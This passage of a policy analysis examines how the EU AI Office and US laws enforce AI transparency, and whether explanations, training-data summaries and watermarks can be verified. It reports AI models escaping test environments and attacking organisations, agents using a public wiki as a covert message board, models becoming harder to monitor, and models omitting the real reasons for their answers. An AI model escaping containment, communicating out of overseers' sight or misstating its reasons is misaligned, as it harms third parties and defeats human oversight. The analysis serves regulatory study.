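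When OpenAI and Anthropic received their requests is less clear. In August, Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every developer because it was already in close contact with some. On 11 September, the Commission would not say whether the two companies had received formal requests. In October, Virkkunen named both as recipients, along with several Chinese companies, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) also dates their requests to October.

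Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that both companies first handed over documents voluntarily and that the Office found the documents insufficient. The Office therefore probably wrote to unresponsive developers in August and to these two companies in October, after their voluntary documents proved inadequate. That would be escalation much as the theory describes it. The October date is not certain, because Virkkunen also said that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models, which could include either company.

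### Missing summaries and real break-ins

The Office sent the copyright requests to developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. A developer that had published a thin summary and replied politely fits neither description. Starting with missing documents was sensible because they are easy to identify, but this kind of pressure mainly gets silent developers to comply formally.

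The security questions dealt more with what developers do in practice. According to Euractiv, the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. A developer can't answer these questions by filling in a standard form, but its answers are still self-reported, and somebody has to check them.

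The Office pressed OpenAI and Anthropic harder after a series of incidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

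These follow-up questions are the clearest sign so far that the Office cares what an answer says as well as whether one is given. A break-in has a victim, so the Office knew something had gone wrong before it read the companies' documents. But if a developer leaves a dataset out of its training summary, nobody outside the company gets a comparable warning.

Even after an incident, a company can meet its formal reporting duty without serving the purpose of that duty. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later the Commission said it had received an incident report from OpenAI, but its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report had arrived. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Cornelißen cites reporting that OpenAI's leadership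 had known about the incident for weeks. Regnier said incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take.

People who spoke to Bloomberg said formal investigations could begin in December or January. On 6 December, Stanciuc quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies. October reports that the Commission was already "investigating" the two companies therefore do not show that it had opened formal proceedings.

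The Commission may also lose the legal argument. The AI Act exempts research, and the break-ins happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks, but some lawyers doubt that the Act covers them. If the first fine comes from these cases, it will probably punish poor risk management. It would show other developers that the Office is willing to impose a fine, but not that it can recognise an uninformative training summary.

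### Who checks the answers

The Office has considerable legal powers but few staff. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most capable models as small and the pool of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. Pour Demain, a policy organisation that campaigns for stronger AI oversight, has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

Pour Demain, two other organisations and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell make a related complaint in an open letter that Uuk summarises. They point out that developers' most demanding duties depend on what the developers themselves declare. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about, for example, how much computing power a developer used or how a model performed in tests. Without that ability, the Office could receive 30 complete sets of answers and be unable to tell which were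 accurate.

The Office has begun to build some expertise. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has been testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra since September. These tests help the EU judge what a model can do but are much less useful for judging a summary of its training data.

New complaint channels may help more. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, describes one for the public, one for whistleblowers and one for companies that build products on another developer's model. Those companies can complain about poor technical documentation, which they are better placed to spot than most readers. Like stock-market analysts, and unlike rejected loan applicants, their engineers have both the skill to notice when a model behaves differently from its documentation and a commercial reason to object. An employee who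 knows which datasets the developer used could expose a false summary, much as Braithwaite's mine safety directors exposed hazards.

National enforcement is further behind. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would serve as their single point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025. The AI Office can still pursue model developers, but national authorities have to enforce most of the rules on chatbot notices and deepfake labels and, from December 2027, most of the rules on high-risk systems, so a country without a working authority has nobody to enforce them.

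### Would the EU withdraw a leading model?

On 11 September, Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall their models. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable. The Commission had not previously raised the possibility in public over specific incidents.

The threat of removal is more credible for a dangerous model than for a badly documented one. If a model kept breaking into hospitals' computers, the companies that rely on it might accept losing it. The Office could also restrict a single version or function, which would disrupt fewer customers.

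A fine is the realistic threat for poor documentation. Christoph calculates that 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Even a small fraction of that would pay for extensive documentation. But the Office's political backing is uncertain. The open letter urged EU leaders to support every step up to fines and removal from the market, which suggests that its signatories were not sure they would.

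### The fine on X

No AI developer has yet gone through this whole process, but the Commission has questioned and fined a social media company, X, over transparency under the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online platforms. The DSA gives the Commission similar powers and a higher maximum fine, 6% of turnover. The Commission opened formal proceedings in December 2023, published preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined X €120 million in December 2025.

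The fine covered three breaches. X sold blue checkmarks, which had once shown that an account was genuine, without properly verifying who the buyers were. Its public database of advertisements was slow to use and left out important information, such as who had paid for an advertisement. X also obstructed researchers who were entitled to its public data.

X's advertising database is the most useful comparison for AI transparency because the Commission penalised formal compliance without substance. X had published the database, but the Commission judged that it didn't serve its purpose. Officials could check this by searching for an advertisement and seeing what came up. They couldn't test a training-data summary in the same way without access to the data.

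The earlier, gentler steps had not brought X into compliance. The preliminary findings of July 2024 had described all three faults, and X was still in breach 17 months later. Christoph argues that other platforms took the DSA more seriously once they saw the Commission ask questions and publish findings, but offers no measurements.

The first responses to the fine looked more like resistance than cooperation. X closed the Commission's advertising account within days and challenged the decision in court in February 2026. The US government, which regards EU platform rules as censorship, imposed an entry ban on Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the DSA. If the AI Office fines an American developer, it can expect similar pressure.

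The decision gave X 60 working days to say how it would stop misleading users with checkmarks, and 90 to submit a plan for fixing the other two faults. That plan, too, could be complete but useless. The fine will have produced substantive compliance if people who see a political advertisement on X can look up who paid for it and researchers get the data they ask for.

The case also gives a rough idea of timing. If the Commission opened proceedings against an AI developer in January 2027 and moved at the same speed, it would issue a fine near the end of 2028. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model several times. Tit-for-tat works poorly when the penalty comes so long after the conduct.

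### Weaker and stronger laws in the United States

California's AB 2013 also requires a summary of training data, but has almost none of the EU's enforcement steps. Shen and colleagues point out that it names no enforcing agency and has no provisions for audits or verification. The state attorney general would probably have to use California's general law on unfair competition, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Courts may count many violations in a single case, so the total could be much larger, but a developer can't easily predict it.

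AB 2013 also sets no standard format for disclosures. The EU requires a template, which at least lets readers compare summaries and notice gaps. California had already tried unstandardised disclosure with privacy notices, and a source quoted by Shen and colleagues called the results "functionally useless". The state's privacy regulator has since taken action against data brokers, but for failing to register and pay a fee. As with the EU's copyright requests, a missing document was the easiest breach to pursue.

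Private lawsuits are unlikely to fill the gap. Under the unfair competition law, an illustrator would have to show that she lost money because the developer failed to disclose its use of her drawings. A loss caused by the use itself would not be enough. She could win a court order or get money back, but couldn't collect penalties. Shen and colleagues expect people in her position to sue under copyright or privacy law instead.

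California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a clearer enforcer and larger penalties than AB 2013. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and prohibits false or misleading statements about how they follow that framework. It also goes further towards substantive compliance than AB 2013, because it requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

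An early dispute shows how much depends on a framework's wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying the safeguards applied only in certain circumstances, which the group had misread. The group could make its allegation, which was not an enforcement action, only because OpenAI had published a framework specific enough to check. Developers who see this may write their next frameworks more vaguely.

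New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, can't yet provide evidence about enforcement because its amended version doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. The maximum penalty rises from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones, so the law will include one step of escalation.

### When an honest summary costs more than a fine

A developer may have a good reason to keep its training summary vague even if it can easily write a better one. Full disclosure can help publishers sue over copyrighted books, and Shen and colleagues point out that it can also expose the developer to claims under privacy law. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, as much as the maximum penalties for 600,000 violations of AB 2013.

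Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer with a turnover of €20 billion expects an honest summary to raise its chance of losing a €1 billion copyright case by ten percentage points. An honest summary would then cost it €100 million on average, while its maximum fine under the AI Act would be €600 million.

| Chance that the Office detects a vague summary | Expected fine at the maximum | Cheaper choice |
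|---|---|---|
| 2% | €12 million | Vague summary |
| 17% | €102 million | Honest summary, just |
| 30% | €180 million | Honest summary |

The Office is unlikely to impose the maximum fine for a first offence. If the fine were €60 million, the vague summary would be cheaper than a detailed one even if the Office were certain to detect it. For enforcement to make the detailed summary the cheaper choice, the expected fine would have to exceed the cost of writing it plus the cost of the lawsuits it could lead to.

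Some developers have less incentive than others to write a vague summary. One that has licensed its data or used only public-domain material can gain customers by saying so. A vague summary also offers limited protection, because publishers who sue anyway may be able to get the details through the court. But authors and publishers most need summaries from the developers with the most to hide, who also have the strongest reason to stay vague.

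One answer would be to separate what the public sees from what the enforcer checks, as the CJEU did with trade secrets in CK's case. The AI Office could compare a developer's public summary with confidential records of its training data. Publishing a false summary would then be riskier, but the developer would not automatically be giving evidence to everyone who might sue. This would not help an author who wants to know whether a developer used a particular book, unless the Office could tell them.

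Shen and colleagues recommend that lawmakers make one agency primarily responsible for enforcement, fund it properly and set penalties in proportion to the scale of the violation. They also warn that policing disclosures can take staff away from cases of more harmful conduct. The AI Office now faces that trade-off, since the same small staff has to handle both missing training summaries and models that break into other companies.

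### What developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index tracks how much AI developers disclose over time. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each developer on 100 indicators, on topics such as training data, computing power, safety tests and how people use the model. A developer gets a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough information.

| Edition | Developers | Average score |
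|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | About 40 |

Legal penalties contributed little to the increase in 2024. The researchers had searched for public information themselves for the first edition, but for the second they asked developers to submit reports. Developers responded by disclosing new information on an average of about 17 indicators, which accounts for most of the 21-point rise. Asking developers directly had a noticeable effect even though the researchers could only publish the results and had no power to fine anyone.

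Scores then fell, even though the EU's duties for new models had begun in August 2025. The researchers had revised their indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, so the two averages are not strictly comparable. But Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data remained one of the areas where developers disclosed least. Since the law requires much less than the index rewards, a developer can score low without breaking it.

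The fall came before the AI Office could fine anyone, so we can't tell from it whether fines work. It does suggest that developers' earlier openness was fragile, and that a legal duty without an enforcer did not preserve it.

The index mostly measures whether developers disclose something specific, and it can't establish that the information is true. Shen and colleagues add that it is unclear what each of the ten data indicators in the 2023 edition was meant to achieve, such as protecting copyright or privacy. The index could still show whether the Office's requests get silent developers to publish. If the Commission named all the developers that received requests, researchers could compare their scores before and after August 2026 with those of developers that received none. To check whether the new summaries were accurate, researchers would still need access to the training data or a reliable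 way to test what it contained.

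## Technical studies: can an enforcer recognise an empty explanation?

An enforcer can check whether a bank's refusal letter gives reasons, whether those reasons drove the model's output, and whether the applicant can use them. Anyone can do the first check by reading the letter. Checking *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation reports what drove the output, also requires access to the model. Checking usefulness requires readers to test the letter on, or at least a way to find out what happens when someone follows its advice.

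### Income times tenure

*Feature attribution*, a common way to find the reasons behind a score, credits each input with a share of the result. A popular version uses *Shapley values*, an idea from game theory. The calculation starts from a reference applicant, switches the inputs one by one to the real applicant's values, and records how much the score changes each time. Because the order of the switches can affect these changes, the calculation averages each input's changes over every possible order.

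Suppose a score is income times tenure (time in the current job), and an applicant has an income of 2 and a tenure of 3, so the score is 6. The reference applicant has an income of 1 and a tenure of 0, and therefore scores 0. If income switches first, the score stays at 0, and tenure then adds all 6 points. If tenure switches first, it adds 3 points and income adds the other 3. On average, income gets 1.5 and tenure 4.5. A different reference applicant reverses the ranking:

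| Reference applicant | Reference score | Income's share | Tenure's share | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 1, tenure 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 | Tenure |
| Income 0, tenure 2 | 0 | 5 | 1 | Income |

Both splits add up to 6 and both calculations are correct. An enforcer who has not specified the reference can't call either false, so a bank can report whichever reason it prefers. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) describes the same effect in neural networks, where a relevant input can become irrelevant under another reference.

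American credit law leaves some of this choice to lenders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that the official commentary on Regulation B requires no single method and gives two as examples, comparing the applicant with people who only just passed or with all applicants. Two lenders with the same model could therefore give the same applicant different reasons and both comply with the law.

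### Methods and tests that disagree

Attribution methods also differ in more than their reference. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, applied six popular methods to the same predictions. One dataset covered 4,937 American defendants, with only seven inputs for each. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for some defendants, meaning that inputs near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods generally disagreed more about 1,000 German loan applicants, who had 20 inputs each. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, report that the median correlation in the 2022 study was below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings.

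Professionals have no settled way to resolve these conflicts. Of the 25 data scientists that Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 had often run into them. One recalled a loan refusal where a bankruptcy counted towards the decision in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

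Testing each explanation against the model doesn't settle whether it is empty, because the tests conflict too. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who has high debts or a missed payment, and an applicant has both. The refusal letter cites only the debts. One common test removes the cited reason and checks whether the result changes. The letter fails this test, because the bank would still refuse the applicant over the missed payment. Another test keeps only the cited reason and checks whether the result stays the same. The letter passes this one, because high debts are enough for a refusal.

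Shanklin and colleagues show that these two tests, and a third that checks the size of each input's share, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that requiring an explanation to be faithful is incomplete because it doesn't specify what the explanation claims about the model. Someone has to choose a test that suits the explanation's purpose.

Their example comes from lending. Researchers at Wells Fargo, an American bank, proposed a method that tells applicants the reasons with the largest Shapley values. Suppose late payments add 3 to an applicant's risk score and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4, but neither adds anything without the other. Shapley values give each of them 2, so a letter with room for two reasons names the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either half of the combination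 would lower the risk score by 4, more than correcting either named problem. If the record of credit use was wrong, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

These problems can arise at an honest bank, but researchers have shown that a firm can also make explanations misleading on purpose.

### Asking a language model for its reasons

A language model that screens applications can write out reasons for its decisions. To test whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones, researchers often add a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model switches to B, a faithful account of its reasons should mention the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic study of reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. For some types of hint, the models' accounts were faithful only 25% of the time.

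Sometimes the reason appears in the model's thinking text, which an applicant would not see. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that the open model GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93% of its thinking texts but in none of its answers, and the gap was about as large in two other models. If banks had to keep the thinking text, a regulator could therefore learn more from it than from the refusal letter. The measurements are uncertain, however. Two automated methods of judging the same outputs put overall faithfulness at 69.7% and 82.6%, so whether a legal minimum of 75% was met would depend on which method the regulator used.

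Even a complete record of a model's written reasoning doesn't show which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restarted small models from different points in their reasoning about maths problems and measured how each step changed the chance of reaching the same answer. In one solution, two steps both looked like routine self-checks, but one made no difference and the other raised the chance from about 52% to 94%. Language models asked to pick out the important steps did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best achievable score. An inspector reading a lending model's reasoning may have similar trouble.

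*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), the study closest to lending, looked for influences that models don't mention. It gave seven models from 2025 pairs of job, loan and university applications that differed in one detail. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often when only a sentence about religion changed. Among the decisions that flipped, it cited religion in 12.4% of its responses. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other, and either explanation could go into a refusal or approval letter without raising suspicion.

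Arcuschin and colleagues needed only to submit applications and read the responses, so their method is practical for an outside auditor. It finds patterns across thousands of applications but can't establish why a particular person was turned down. The effect of religion was also small and made no difference to most applicants.

Changing the input can also help with single results. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an automated investigator that edits a prompt in 5 to 15 ways and reruns the model each time. In one case, a model misstated which numbers a short piece of code could return. The investigator's hypothesis was that the names "max" and "min" in the code were causing the errors. Replacing them with "a" and "b" cut the errors from 26 in 30 attempts to 1 in 30.

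The same researchers tested three tools that read a model's internal activity, and none helped another AI system predict which edits would change the model's behaviour. For now, an enforcer would probably learn more by rerunning a model on altered applications than by examining its internal activity. An enforcer could also compare the model's stated reasons with Shapley values, as *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) does for loan repayment and bankruptcy, but a mismatch might only reflect the choice of reference.

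### True reasons that do not help

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for language models' explanations of themselves, and that researchers should ask whether people can act on the explanations. People may be unable to act on an explanation even when every reason it states is true.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for American public housing. The family has assets over the limit and owns a suitable home, either of which disqualifies it. A language model correctly explained that the assets were too high, but if the family brought them under the limit and applied again, the agency would still refuse it because of the home.

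Arunkumar V had 20 language models write 141,750 explanations under seven sets of rules, including those for food assistance and student aid, and calculated whether changing the facts each explanation cited could reverse the decision. The study measured how well different checks separated explanations that could help from those that couldn't, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For refusals with several possible reasons, checking whether an explanation cited a true reason scored 0.49. GPT-6 Luna, a language model used as a judge, scored 0.62 when asked whether the reasons were correct and 0.97 when asked whether acting on them would work. An enforcer who checks only whether an explanation is true could therefore miss most of the useless ones.

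The strongest models gave reasons that could reverse the decision in 92% to 99% of these cases, compared with 23% to 70% for small open models. Telling the weaker models to name every rule behind the refusal improved their explanations considerably. A regulator could impose the same requirement on agencies and banks.

These success rates are generous, because an explanation counted as helpful if any change to the facts it cited would reverse the decision, even one it didn't suggest. When three of the smaller models had to tell the person exactly what to change, following their advice reversed the decision only 17% to 21% of the time. No real applicants took part. The calculation requires the exact decision rules, which are public for housing benefits but usually secret for credit scores.

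### What a model reveals about its training data

To check a training-data summary, the enforcer has to find out what went into a model rather than why it produced a result. Shen and colleagues sort training-data disclosures into five levels. The last column of the table covers what an outsider could check with access to the model but not to the developer's records.

| Level | What the developer provides | What the model alone can confirm |
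|---|---|---|
| 1a | A description of the data, such as its sources, size and any copyrighted or personal content | Very little, though some omissions may show in the model's behaviour |
| 1b | How the developer obtained the data, including licences, consent and workers' pay | Almost nothing |
| 2a | Answers on whether a particular work is in the data | Some works the developer used, but not that it left a work out |
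| 2b | A sample or part of the data | Whether the model probably trained on the sample, but not what is missing |
| 2c | All the data | Whether the model probably trained on it, but not that it is complete |

California's AB 2013 requires only level 1 disclosures. An illustrator who wants to know whether Grok was trained on a particular drawing needs a level 2a disclosure, which no current policy requires.

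If a model reproduces a page of a novel, that is good evidence, but not proof, that the developer used the novel. Models can sometimes complete a passage word for word by combining fragments, even if the passage never appeared in their training data. Access to the data helps a great deal, but an inspector who searches it for exact phrases will still miss translations and paraphrases.

The first AB 2013 summaries contain little that anyone could test. OpenAI's summary lists publicly available data, partner data, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. That description would fit many large language models, so it is hard to imagine evidence that could prove it false. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, though it admitted that the data may include copyrighted and personal material. Anthropic gave the most detail. Shen and colleagues judged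 none of the three specific enough to protect people's data or copyright.

Authors could create better evidence by putting unique phrases in their work and later testing whether a model has learned them. A developer could also register a cryptographic fingerprint of its dataset before training, so that an auditor could detect a swap. Both ideas need more research, partly because developers may be able to filter out the phrases and even a trivial edit to the dataset changes its fingerprint.

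### Labels that disappear

Software can scan for the machine-readable marks that Article 50 of the AI Act requires, so they look easier to verify. But Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues (2026) explain in *Transparency as Architecture* that the Act doesn't define its criteria for the marks' quality, which are that they be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as is technically feasible. When the paper appeared in March 2026, standards bodies were still working out what those words should mean in practice.

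Ordinary use can destroy a mark. Compressing, resizing or cropping an image can remove its watermark, and editing or paraphrasing can remove a text's. One company's detector may also fail to recognise another company's marks. If a journalist carefully revises a fact-check that an AI system drafted, the article should become more reliable, but the mark showing that AI helped to write it is unlikely to survive. No common format adequately records which parts the journalist wrote.

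An inspector who finds an unmarked picture online therefore can't tell whether the provider failed to mark it, somebody removed the mark by accident, or a person made the picture. This is another form of null compliance. The inspector could get a clearer answer by generating 100 pictures with the provider's own tool, scanning them, and scanning them again after routine compression and cropping. A provider that never adds marks would fail the first scan. A standard would still have to set how many marks must survive the compression and cropping.

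### What an enforcer could test now

An authority can detect explanations that contain no usable information by asking readers to predict how a bank would decide altered applications, the substitute for analysts' forecasts described earlier. Suppose 20 people read a refusal letter and each answers a different yes-or-no question about an altered application, with "yes" correct for half of the questions. The authority fails any letter that produces fewer than 14 correct answers. Readers of an empty letter can only guess, so it will fail about 94% of the time. A letter that gives each reader an 85% chance of answering correctly will fail only about 2% of the time.

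The authority should also ask the same questions of people who have not seen the letter, since anyone can guess that lower debts help. This kind of test measures what readers learn, whereas the reading-level formula in the student experiments would have failed one of the best handouts because it used the name of the disease.

Fixing the reference makes it possible to prove that some explanations are wrong. Shanklin and colleagues recommend a reference close to the standard for approval, because the letter has to explain why the bank refused the applicant instead of approving them. That helps, but it isn't precise enough, because two references that exactly meet the standard can produce different explanations. Suppose the pass mark for income times tenure is 8, and the applicant has an income of 2 and a tenure of 3, so their score of 6 falls short by 2. If the reference is a successful applicant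 with an income of 2 and a tenure of 4, the whole shortfall comes from tenure. If it is one with an income of 4 and a tenure of 2, income lowers the score by 5 and tenure raises it by 3.

A regulator would therefore have to specify one reference profile, such as the average of applicants who only just passed, or make the bank declare one in advance. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions, and offer a ten-item checklist for reporting them. A bank that had to file such a checklist before using a model could not later choose a convenient reference profile or method. An auditor could repeat the calculation and prove a letter wrong if it cited tenure when the result was income.

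Repeating the calculation requires access to the model. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should have at least black-box access, meaning they can submit any input and see the output, but not the code. This protects most trade secrets and provides evidence that clearly comes from the system itself. The AI Office can already demand more than this from developers of general-purpose models.

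Suppose one in ten of a bank's letters gives a false reason, and that rerunning the application with the stated factor changed always exposes it. An auditor who checks 30 random letters this way has about a 96% chance of finding at least one false reason. Someone who just reads the letters will notice a false reason only if it looks implausible. The auditor should check the model's score as well as its decision, because an applicant with high debts and a missed payment will still be refused if only one of them changes. The bank must also supply the version of the model that made the original decision.

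Cen and Alur compare an audit to a statistical hypothesis test. The authority could start by presuming that the bank's reasons are true, and reject that presumption only if the test results would be very unlikely for an honest bank. It would decide beforehand what risk of a false accusation to accept. This could help authorities that hesitate to send even a warning without evidence that would stand up in court. Black-box tests can't show whether the bank meant to mislead anyone, so an authority would still need documents or witnesses to punish deliberate deception.

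These tests don't have to be perfect to be worthwhile. In the earlier invented example, raising the detection rate from 2% to 30% cut the necessary fine from 200 to about 13. Computing costs need not be a serious obstacle. Karvonen and colleagues spent roughly $1 to $2 on each full investigation of a language model's behaviour, so 1,000 similar checks would cost about $2,000 at most. The larger expenses would be recruiting readers and employing staff who know which facts in an application to change.
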